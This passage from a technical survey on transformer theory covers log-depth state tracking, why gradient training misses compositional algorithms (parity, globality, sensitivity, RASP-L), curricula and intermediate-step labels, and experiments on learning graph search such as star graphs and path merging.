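Doubling also works for state tracking, because a network can group the rearrangements in any way as long as it keeps them in order. To combine eight of them, it can combine adjacent ones in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. After these three rounds, one position holds the overall effect. Five objects have only 120 possible rearrangements, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every combination of two, and the feedforward step can store it.

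Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for an ordinary transformer needs four layers per round plus five more, or 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers for *n* rearrangements. The table compares this with connectivity for two common model sizes and for GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

| Layers | Most vertices (connectivity) | Most rearrangements (state tracking) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 64 |
| 80 | 2.1 billion | 262,144 |
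| 96 | 550 billion | 4.2 million |

Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives a figure of 107 rearrangements for 32 layers, which ignores the rounding in their formula. The constructions guarantee these figures, but a more efficient network might do more with the same depth. A looped transformer needs eight layers per round plus nine more, partly because it has to compute which positions are still in use.

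*Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling* (2026) builds this kind of tree into a language model. The network learns an operation that combines the summaries of two neighboring stretches of text, and the architecture applies it in a fixed tree. The depth grows logarithmically with the text's length, and the number of operations grows linearly. The learned operation need not give the same result for every grouping, so the output can depend on how the tree divides the text.

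In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) were the first to prove that transformers can track state with logarithmic depth, though the transformer's weights had to change with the input length. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The effect of a stretch of input is a list of the final state for each possible starting state, and two such lists combine into one. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length a "shortcut". Their constructions give the right answer on every input, unlike shortcuts that work only on the training distribution.

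For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. The light switch takes one layer, since attention can count the flips and the feedforward step can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues also found a two-layer solution for a walker in a corridor who moves left or right but stops at the walls. This solution finds the last time the walker was at a wall.

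More generally, a theorem from the 1960s shows how to break automata down into simple parts. For a large class, the solvable automata, the only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that the input can overwrite. One layer can handle either kind of part, and the number of layers depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. The automaton that tracks five objects is not solvable, so the depth it needs grows with the length of the input unless TC0 equals NC1.

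### What logarithmic depth should not reach

Doubling works because two jumps in a row make one jump, which takes up no more space than either of them. Some procedures have no such short summary. Suppose the prompt describes a circuit with 100 gates in each level, and the task is to find its output. A network could work through the levels one at a time, but to use doubling it would have to combine levels before it knew their inputs. The obvious summary of ten levels is a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, one for every possible input.

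Circuit evaluation is complete for P, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has ruled it out. If they are right, a transformer cannot evaluate every circuit even if its depth grows as log *n*, or as any fixed power of log *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems of this kind, such as deciding whether a set of rules like "if A and B, then C" can all hold together, or whether a text fits a grammar described in the prompt. For these tasks, a transformer may need roughly one more layer for every step in the longest chain of dependent steps.

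### Does training reach these depths?

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether trained networks need as much depth as the theory suggests. They had networks track rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, which are as hard to track as all 120. At every position, the network had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Each network trained on 100 million sequences. One group of networks had a width of 512 and six to 24 layers, and the other had six layers and a width of 128 to 1,024. Merrill and Sabharwal defined a network's reach as the last position at which it was right at least 95% of the time.

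For a reach of *n* tokens, the results fit two lines closely:

depth = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8 (*r*² = 0.93)

*n* = 7.2 log₂ width − 41.7 (*r*² = 0.98)

An *r*² of 1 would be a perfect fit. The lines give these values:

| Layers (width 512) | Reach in tokens | Width (six layers) | Reach in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

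Adding about five layers doubles the reach, while doubling the width adds only seven tokens. At that rate, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2⁴⁹, or more than 500 trillion, to match the 313 tokens of the 24-layer network. This estimate extrapolates far from only four widths, so the exact number is meaningless, but width is clearly a poor substitute for depth on this task.

The trained networks used fewer layers than the proof requires. The formula 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 gives 41 layers for 313 tokens, and it guarantees that 24 layers are enough for only 16 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude from the slopes that the trained networks use depth slightly less efficiently than the best construction, since they need 4.8 layers per doubling of input length instead of four. But the trained networks need far fewer layers for short inputs, and if both trends continued, they would need more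 than the construction only beyond about 67 million tokens. The comparison somewhat favors the trained networks, because they had to reach only 95% accuracy, while the proof requires perfect accuracy. The straight line also doesn't show that the networks learned to combine rearrangements in a tree, because any method with logarithmic depth would produce one.

Merrill and Sabharwal kept only the best run at each setting, so the fit describes the best that training achieved. The number of runs also varied, from three for the 15-layer networks to eight for the 24-layer ones, which probably biases the fit in favor of depth. The maximum sequence length is unclear because the main text gives 1,024, while the appendix gives 128 for the first runs and 512 for later ones.

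Liu and colleagues had similar success with 19 automata, including the full set of 120 rearrangements. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, at least one network got more than 99% of the answers right on new sequences of the same kind, and the harder automata required more layers. These results were again the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and some networks got worse as it went on.

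Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. On the light-switch task, the networks made more mistakes when they had rarely seen that number of flips in training. This suggests that they were counting the flips and had learned which counts are odd, a method that fails on unfamiliar counts. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* reports that transformers learn state tracking fairly efficiently at one fixed length but need much more data when they train on several lengths at once.

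Merrill and Sabharwal labeled every position, so a sequence of 300 rearrangements also contained the answers for the first two, the first three and so on. Even with this help, their transformers could not learn long sequences directly. The researchers had to start with sequences of length two, then four, and keep doubling. They suspect that as long as a network gets the early positions wrong, the later ones add mostly noise to the training signal. Liu and colleagues hid some of the labels in the task with all 120 rearrangements. As labels became scarcer, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while a recurrent network remained accurate.

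## Why can training miss an algorithm that the network can represent?

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so it usually finds an algorithm only if partial progress toward it lowers the loss. On many multi-step tasks the loss stays flat, because a network that has learned four out of five steps scores no better than one that guesses. Even when the training loss reaches zero, many functions fit the training data, so the network may have learned one that fails on other inputs.

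### When partial progress earns nothing

Suppose a prompt lists five permutations of 16 items, σ₁ to σ₅, and names a starting item *x*. Each permutation is random and independent of the others, and every prompt has new ones. The network must output

*y* = σ₅(σ₄(σ₃(σ₂(σ₁(*x*)))))

Take a network that applies the first four permutations correctly but can't yet use the fifth. It knows which item enters σ₅, but a random permutation is equally likely to send that item to any of the 16. The network can do no better than give every answer a probability of 1/16. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so here it is

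−ln(1/16) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

A network that ignores the prompt and gives every answer equal probability has exactly the same loss. It doesn't matter which permutation is missing. Without σ₃, for example, the item could be any of the 16 after the third step, and the last two permutations only reshuffle the possibilities.

Learning all five steps badly improves accuracy very little. Suppose the network performs each step correctly with probability *p* and otherwise passes on a random item. Its accuracy is then 1/16 + (15/16)*p*⁵. With *p* = 0.5, accuracy rises from 6.25% to 9.2%. With *p* = 0.1, which is closer to the start of training, it rises by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, a gain that noise in the training examples easily hides.

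On other tasks, partial work improves accuracy. If the task is to report the majority result of five coin flips, a network that uses only four of them can be right 81% of the time.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports that transformers learned a single operation far better than a composition of operations. Each prompt began with a header that assigned arbitrary tokens to numbers. One transformer learned to decode a token with 100% accuracy within 1,500 training steps. Another, which had to decode a token, add a constant and output the token for the result, reached only 18.6% accuracy after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When the tokens kept the same meanings in every prompt, the transformer did learn the arithmetic.

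### Parity and statistical queries

The best-studied case of this difficulty is the parity of a hidden set of bits. Each example is a string of 30 random bits, labeled by whether ten particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. The learner isn't told which ten bits matter, and there are C(30,10) = 30,045,015 ways to choose them. If it picks nine correctly and one wrongly, its label is correct only when the bit it missed equals the bit it wrongly included. That happens half the time, so it scores 50%, the same as if it had picked none correctly.

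The examples contain plenty of information. Each example is an equation in 30 unknowns, and ordinary elimination usually finds the ten bits from a few more than 30 examples. But gradient descent works with averages over batches of examples instead of solving the equations.

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model of such learners in the 1990s. The learner chooses a quantity and receives only its average over all examples, which may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. An average over *m* examples has an error of about 1/√*m*, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples.

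Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so a single quantity (suitably scaled) can have a correlation above the tolerance τ with at most 1/τ² of them. Zero is an acceptable reply for all the others, so the learner can't tell them apart, and each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 candidates per query, so 30 million candidates require about 3,000 queries, which a computer can easily handle. But there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 bits out of 100, which would require about 10²⁵ queries.

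### Composition from final answers alone

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of this kind for composition. The prompt lists *k* permutations of *N* items. The task is to compose them, alternating with *k* hidden permutations that are the same in every example and never appear in the prompt. Similarly, a prompt may say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, but working out when John plays also requires the unstated fact that quarterbacks play football.

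A transformer with log₂ *k* + 1 layers can represent the task by pointer doubling, and roughly *Nk* examples contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations. Yet a statistical-query learner that sees only *k*-fold answers needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows as *N* to a power proportional to *k*. Wang and colleagues convert this into a number of examples, *m*, using the rule of thumb that the query tolerance τ is about 1/√*m*. The result holds for any architecture, but it treats gradient descent as a statistical-query learner, which is only an approximation. They also used Adam to train a standard transformer encoder on four-fold compositions alone, and it failed to learn them.

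The bound also concerns a whole class of functions, one for each choice of hidden permutations. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that such proofs usually show only that some function in the class is hard. A learner could still find a particular function easily if its initial weights happened to suit that function. The five-permutation task has no hidden part, so it is a single function and the bound doesn't apply. Newer proofs show that gradient descent has trouble even with one fixed function, the parity of all the bits. A reduction extends this result to compositions whose facts are all in the prompt.

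Reinforcement learning on final answers, a common way to train reasoning models, can run into the same problem. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) study a simplified language model that picks one of several fixed skills at each step, and a checker tests only the final answer. For each skill at each step, they divide the probability of passing the check if the model picks that skill by the probability if it doesn't. Training makes the skill more likely if this ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1.

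When the right skills have a clear advantage, training finds the whole sequence in a number of rounds that grows with the square of its length. In a task like the five permutations, the advantage is slight, with a ratio barely above 1, as long as the other steps are mostly guesses. Barzilai and colleagues show that learning without a clear advantage can take exponential time or settle on a wrong sequence. Their model already has the skills and learns only which to use, so the quadratic bound doesn't cover a network that must also learn the skills.

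### How much of the input must a network see at once?

Parity and composition are both hard because no small part of the input reveals anything about the answer. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define a measure of this called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, give usable information about the answer. "Usable" means that the mutual information shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*, where *n* is the input length. A majority vote has a globality of zero, because the counts alone determine the answer. The parity of ten bits out of 30 has a globality of ten.

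The main example is the cycle task. The prompt lists the edges of a graph with 2*n* vertices and asks whether a path joins two of them. Half of the graphs are a single cycle, with the two queried vertices on opposite sides. The other half are two cycles of *n* vertices each, with one queried vertex in each cycle. Every vertex has two edges, which rules out the edge-counting shortcut. Any *n* − 1 edges are too few to complete a cycle, and the pieces they form look the same in both kinds of graph, so the globality is at least *n*.

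Abbe and colleagues trained transformers of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, and the training time rose roughly exponentially with *n*. The smallest model did not learn the task for cycles of seven or more vertices within 100,000 steps, even though each step used 512 new examples.

They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that high globality prevents learning, and only for one variant of the cycle task. In this variant, the graph is either one cycle of 3*n* vertices or three cycles of *n*, and each vertex has a label (a, b or c) and a number for its distance from a starting vertex. Swapping the labels at any one distance produces an equally likely input. A network with random initial weights is no more likely to favor one labeling than another,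 and the answers under different labelings are almost uncorrelated, so the gradient contains almost no information about the true answer.

The proof covers transformers of polynomial size with random initial weights, random position encodings and no mask. It holds for any differentiable loss, and it assumes gradient descent on the loss averaged over all possible inputs, with limited precision or added noise. It includes networks with enough layers to solve the task, since deep networks can also have polynomial size. But most language models have a mask, and Abbe and colleagues note that a mask, or position encodings that single out the relevant tokens, could make some high-globality tasks learnable.

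Low globality doesn't guarantee that a network learns the intended algorithm, either. For example, connectivity in random graphs has low globality because edge counts correlate with the answer, so a network could rely on those counts instead of checking for a path.

The parity of all the bits has low globality, because the number of 1s determines the answer, and Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformers can learn it by memorizing which counts are odd. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on parity, the models failed to fit even the training examples. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) also lists parity as a task where its predictions differ from the globality measure's.

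### Many functions fit the same data

Even if a network fits its training data perfectly, the data rarely determine what it has learned. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits. If a network trains on 128 of them, the labels of the other 896 could each be 0 or 1, so 2⁸⁹⁶ functions fit the data. The network's labels for those 896 strings depend on which of these functions training favors.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, ran this experiment with random functions and training sets of 128 to 512 strings. The networks filled in the missing labels with functions that were less sensitive than the originals. A function's sensitivity is the number of bits that would change the answer if individually flipped, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 101 bits, the parity of all the bits has a sensitivity of 101, because every flip changes the answer. A majority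 vote has a sensitivity of about eight, because a single flip can change the answer only when the vote is 51 to 50. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of one.

Attention makes transformers fragile when they compute sensitive functions, whose output can change when one input bit flips. When a head averages over *n* tokens, flipping one bit shifts the average by only about 1/*n*. If that flip has to reverse the answer, the network must greatly amplify the difference, using large weights or layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. A slight change in the weights then disturbs the amplification.

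Hahn and Rofin prove that if a network outputs 1 or −1, even a tiny random change to its weights alters the output on long enough inputs by an average squared amount of at least

sensitivity / *n*

minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity this equals 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. So a network that computes parity sits at an isolated point, surrounded by networks that do much worse on long inputs. For a majority vote or the first bit, the bound approaches zero. The result also explains why networks that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones, because any small error in the weights is enough to ruin the answers once the input is long enough.

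In their experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility grew with length for parity but was orders of magnitude lower for majority and other less sensitive functions. In 39 successful training runs on the parity of 25 bits, the fragility jumped just as the loss fell to zero, which shows that a transformer can reach a fragile solution when the input is short.

The theorem covers unmasked encoders with a single output and squared-error loss on uniformly random bits. It describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes, and it holds only in the limit of long inputs. Altabaa and colleagues could compare sensitivity with training results on nine tasks, and sensitivity correctly predicted which were easy or hard for six of them. The networks failed on the other three, binary addition and two tasks that combine bits from listed positions, even though their low sensitivity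 suggested they would be easy.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, measure simplicity by the length of a program. They designed a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line translates into at most one transformer layer. It has no loops. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to work on longer inputs if:

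1. a single transformer can represent the solution at every length;
2. a short RASP-L program computes it;
3. the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

In tests on decoders trained from scratch, four skills that have short programs extended to longer inputs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common item, copying a list of distinct items, and sorting. For example, a network trained on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers was almost perfect up to 150. Addition and parity have no short program, and accuracy on them was no better than chance when inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

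More convincing evidence comes from using the conjecture to change the outcome. Addition has a short program if the output starts with the last digit and every digit has a marker for its place. With both changes, most networks trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers. Networks got worse at finding the most common item when they had to write out steps, as expected, because those steps have no short program.

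A test with 20 bits illustrates the third condition. The label was 1 only if all the bits were 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training, so a rule that checks only the first 15 bits fits the training data as well as one that checks all 20. The theory that networks prefer low-degree polynomials predicts that the transformer will learn the 15-bit rule. In RASP-L, however, the 20-bit rule is the shorter program, because it takes one line and ignoring the last five bits takes more. The transformer learned the 20-bit rule and got every answer right when the last five bits included a zero.

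More varied data can rule out a bad rule. When two random numbers are added, a carry rarely travels far, so a network that handles only short carries gets most additions right. Zhou and colleagues balanced the training data to include long carries. Networks could then add longer numbers than they had trained on, even when the output started with the first digit, though the markers were still necessary.

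The conjecture does not define "short" precisely, and finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable. Nobody can therefore fully check the third condition in advance. Abbe and colleagues also doubt that a short program is enough, because they expect a large network with random weights to start with a chaotic mixture of many computations.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a related language whose programs move information between positions only by counting. The proof assumes a learner that picks the simplest transformer fitting every input up to some length, and gradient descent may not do this. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) bounds how long the training inputs must be for one class of these programs, and this length can grow exponentially with the number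 of attention heads.

In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, C-RASP correctly predicted whether networks would generalize to longer inputs on 13 of 16 tasks, the best result of the seven theories they compared. Membership in TC0 correctly predicted only eight. But C-RASP is based on counting and can't express even a single lookup by content, which transformers do learn and generalize to longer inputs. It therefore can't explain why transformers learn one hop but not two.

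### Labels for the steps, and easier examples

Labels for the intermediate steps remove the all-or-nothing problem. In the five-permutation task, suppose the network must also output the item after each step, and the loss is the average over all five outputs. The first output depends only on *x* and σ₁, so the network can learn it without learning the others. The second output then requires applying only one more permutation.

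| Steps learned | Loss with a label for the answer only | Loss with labels for all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 2.77 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Wies and colleagues (2022) gave an early proof of this advantage in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. As Barzilai and colleagues summarize it, a model that produces its output one token at a time can learn some problems in polynomial time with labels for the steps, but would need exponential time without them. For parity, the labels can be running totals, each of which depends on the previous total and one new bit. This lowers the globality to two for any number of bits. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with such labels to compute the parity of 200 bits out of 400, and the transformers learned it. Those transformers also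 output each total and took it back as input, which has separate benefits.

Extra room for intermediate results isn't enough without labels for those results. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares language models that work through extra hidden states before answering with models that answer directly. When training rewarded only the final answer, the extra hidden states brought no material improvement, while models trained on written steps did much better. The drawback of labels is that someone has to know the steps and supply them.

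A curriculum adds easier problems to the training data but needs labels only for final answers. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn *k*-fold composition efficiently if it trains on one-fold compositions first, then two-fold, four-fold and so on. Once a layer computes two-fold compositions, the next layer only has to combine two of them to compute a four-fold one, so the loss falls as soon as it starts combining them. The number of examples required grows as *k*⁴*N*⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially in *k*.

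Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for training on a mixture of all these lengths at once, so the theory doesn't require training on them in order. The layers still learn in order, because a layer gets no useful gradient until the layer before it works. Abbe and colleagues saw a similar result on the cycle task when they trained a transformer on a mixture of cycle sizes from two to seven. It began to learn size seven within 30,000 steps, although training on that size alone had failed in 100,000 steps.

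The network in the proofs is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one attention head per layer and no feedforward steps, and the researchers set some of its weights by hand. Training uses cross-entropy loss and takes a single large gradient step for each attention layer. But the mixture also helps a more ordinary network. The standard encoder that had failed when trained only on four-fold compositions learned them when trained on 100,000 examples of one-, two- and four-fold compositions.

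In pretrained language models, the order of training problems seems to matter more than the theory suggests. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B to choose the next step of a proof in one forward pass. The hardest problems required it to look 256 steps ahead. The model reached 98% accuracy with a curriculum that went from easy to hard problems, but stalled at about 45% with the same amount of computation when the problems were mixed from the start. The curriculum also introduced new words gradually, so the order of difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

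The amount of lookahead added at each stage also mattered. The model reached 256 steps when each stage added eight, but got stuck at 128 when each stage added 64. In Wang and colleagues' proof, every stage can double the length. For facts that a model must recall from its weights, Yao and colleagues found that a curriculum reduced but did not eliminate the exponential data requirement.

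## What do transformers learn when trained to search graphs?

Transformers can learn to search small graphs, but what they learn depends heavily on the training examples. On one very easy search task, ordinary training produces networks that do no better than guessing.

### The star graph

A star graph has a center and several arms of equal length. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the center and the tip of one arm, and the network must write out the path between them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* as a minimal test of planning. Here is a prompt with two arms:

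4→12, 3→6, 1→8, 9→4, 3→9, 6→1; start 3, goal 12

The answer is 3, 9, 4, 12. The only choice is at the first step, between 9 and 6. Working forward requires following both arms to see which ends at 12. Working backward is easier, because only one edge leads into 12 (from 4), one into 4 (from 9) and one into 9 (from 3).

In ordinary training, the input at each step contains the correct answer up to that point, a practice called teacher forcing. When the network has to predict the 4, the 9 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the edge 9→4. It can find every later vertex the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once a network has learned the cheat, searching improves only its prediction at the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning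 just part of the search doesn't improve that prediction, as in the task with five permutations.

Researchers trained two transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 graphs of each shape. The networks fitted the training answers, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm no more often than chance. When given a random first step along an arm, they nearly always followed that arm to its tip, whether or not it led to the goal.

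Bachmann and Nagarajan also reversed the answers so that the path began at the goal, and even small networks trained from scratch solved the task. In another experiment, they prevented the cheat by replacing the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens. Networks trained this way succeeded only on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the last vertices of the path first.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with two million training graphs. None of 11 runs succeeded for any number of arms from two to five. Networks that had to output only the first step also failed, although the cheat is useless for that step. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the cheat, which does harm by using up training signal that might have taught the network to search.

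### What makes the star graph learnable

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on up to 100 million freshly generated graphs. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs of nine vertices, but several small changes made the task learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the revealed vertices at random;
- training the network to rank all the vertices still to come, with the nearest first;
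- choosing a goal anywhere along an arm instead of always at the tip;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on trees with a particular branching pattern, then testing on stars.

Moving the goal and mixing the lengths don't block the cheat at all, so blocking it isn't necessary. All five changes add easier versions of the same search. For example, the network has to trace back only one edge to find the first step when the goal is two steps from the center, and two edges when it is three steps away. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it lacks these intermediate problems.

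One of his negative results suggests that tracing an arm is harder to learn than choosing one. He had networks first write out the two ends of every arm, which requires following edges but not choosing between arms. Only four of 80 runs learned the task. None of the successful changes worked reliably once the graphs had more or longer arms.

Training transformers to predict further ahead also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used star graphs with two arms. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they added, but training to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples. They explain this by analyzing a simplified two-layer network, in which the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal and the second layer can then find the vertex before it.

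They also tested binary trees, where every step toward the goal involves a choice and the cheat can't work. Next-token training improved with more data, but training the network to predict several tokens at once was still better in most settings. On 3-SAT puzzles, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with seven-token prediction.

Other training objectives can avoid the failure too. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks that also learned to predict their own next internal state solved star graphs of every shape tested. Diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer in any order, reached near-perfect accuracy in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), though some runs stalled.

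### Search in graphs with many paths

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) studies directed graphs without cycles, in which paths can branch and rejoin. The prompt lists the edges and gives a start and a goal, and the network outputs only the next vertex on a path to the goal.

Lookahead is a measure of how difficult a graph search is. It is the length of the path from the start to the goal, or of the longest other branch from the start that stays separate from that path, whichever is shorter. If the goal is five steps away and the only wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because a network can rule out the wrong branch by following both for two steps.

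The researchers trained three six-layer transformers on 883 million examples each, with graphs of up to 41 vertices. Only the training graphs differed:

| Training graphs | How they were built | Result on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Random edges, random start and goal | Low accuracy on long searches, even at a lookahead of five |
| Star | Random number and length of arms | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
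| Balanced | Every lookahead up to 20 equally often | Near perfect on all three kinds |

Naive graphs rarely require much search. Most have a lookahead of one or two, and a lookahead above six is astronomically unlikely. For the balanced graphs, the researchers first chose a lookahead and built a path of that length from start to goal, then added wrong branches at least as long. They also added a chain leading into the start, so that the start wouldn't stand out as the only vertex with no incoming edge. Extra vertices with random connections made edge counts uninformative. (Ye and colleagues also changed what a network learned by changing its training graphs, in their case by limiting the diameter.)

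A network given balanced training on lookaheads of up to 12 also worked at lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not beyond.

Saparov and colleagues succeeded where Bachmann and Nagarajan had failed. Frydenlund attributes this to the mixture of shapes and lengths in the data Saparov and colleagues used, which supplied the easier problems. Unlike Bachmann and Nagarajan, they also used no mask in these experiments, so every position could attend to the whole graph.

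### How the trained network searches

Saparov and colleagues found that their networks use an algorithm they call path merging. The vector for each vertex stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In each layer, attention finds a vertex at the edge of that set and copies in the set stored there. This is pointer doubling with sets in place of single jumps, so it also works when paths branch. On a chain from vertex 1 to vertex 9, the ideal version needs three merges:

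| Merge | Set at vertex 1 | Set copied in | New set at vertex 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 2–3, from vertex 2 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5, from vertex 3 | 1–5 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 5–9, from vertex 5 | 1–9 |

All the other vertices merge their sets at the same time. A network can also run the algorithm in reverse and store, for each vertex, the vertices that can reach it.

To find this algorithm, the researchers changed parts of the computation and measured the effects:

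1. They ran the network on one graph and recorded its attention weights and its answer.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight for the final position to zero, then to a high value. If the score of the network's answer fell by more than a threshold, they marked that weight as important.
3. They did the same in earlier layers, and also marked weights that affected an important weight in the last layer.
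4. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of the input and checks what changes inside the network. They swapped a vertex's number for an unused one, or removed the code for one position, while holding the earlier attention patterns fixed. If the match between a query and a key changed, the attention step depended on that vertex or position.
5. Starting from the first layer, they kept the attention steps whose required information could have arrived through earlier steps, and discarded those that did not lead to the answer.

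Saparov and colleagues counted a graph as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every vertex on the path from start to goal into the final position. Across 2,000 test graphs, path merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers. The same analysis did not find path merging in an untrained network, so it is unlikely that the method finds merges everywhere. But the analysis discards steps that are not merges, and the researchers accept that the networks may also use other rules.

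When merging sets, a vertex often copied one that was not the largest available. Five full doublings would cover 32 steps, more than any of these graphs required, so training did not require the network to double efficiently. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed on lookaheads above 14.

### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues next trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starts per size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy within 236 million examples fell toward zero. The limit on examples may partly explain this decline, because their six-layer network had learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices from almost four times as many examples.

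They then fixed the maximum size at 31 vertices and varied the size of the network. Larger networks reached an early plateau in the loss sooner, but network size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past the plateau. The pattern was similar in masked transformers with rotary position encodings, which are closer in design to current language models.

Saparov and colleagues infer that making transformers bigger will not give them robust search abilities. This is a broad conclusion to draw from these experiments. The networks in the graph-size experiment had a hidden size of only 16, and all the networks had one attention head per layer, which may limit how many sets a vertex can merge at once. The researchers also acknowledge that search might emerge in much larger models, and suggest that a curriculum or a looped transformer could help.

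*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested far larger models on star graphs. The models had to give only the first step of the path. Each model was trained on arms of a single length, so it could not learn from easier problems. The test was lenient, since a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

| Model | Longest arms on which it passed |
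|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), given examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The larger models easily handled more arms, but an enormous increase in size let them handle only a few more steps. Adding layers, width or heads did not help the small transformer either. When a small network failed at four steps, it spread its attention almost evenly over the arms, while networks that succeeded on graphs with three or more arms concentrated their attention on the path back from the goal.

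Models trained on shorter arms could handle up to eight steps, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the procedure, rather than carrying it out over longer distances.

The curriculum of Huang, Nickell and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It taught a small model to look 256 steps ahead in proofs, where facts act as vertices and rules as edges. Transformers can therefore learn long searches, and the choice of training problems has mattered far more than model size.

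### Writing out the search

Saparov and colleagues also tested whether intermediate steps would help. One version used depth-first search, which follows edges to unvisited vertices until it can go no further, then goes back and tries another branch. The network received the graph and the vertices visited so far, and had to predict the next one. Three-layer networks learned this for every graph size tested, but larger graphs required more training. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, bigger networks learned from fewer examples, but training them took no less computation because each example required more.

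In the other version, called selection-inference, the network first chose a visited vertex with an unvisited neighbor, then chose the neighbor. Four-layer networks again had more trouble as graphs grew, and larger networks had no advantage on graphs of up to 45 vertices.

A lack of serial depth cannot explain these difficulties, because each written step needs only a few layers. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for depth-first search on graphs of a given size, using vectors whose length is proportional to the number of vertices. One attention head in the second layer favors unvisited neighbors and a weaker one favors backtracking, so the network backtracks only when there are no unvisited neighbors.

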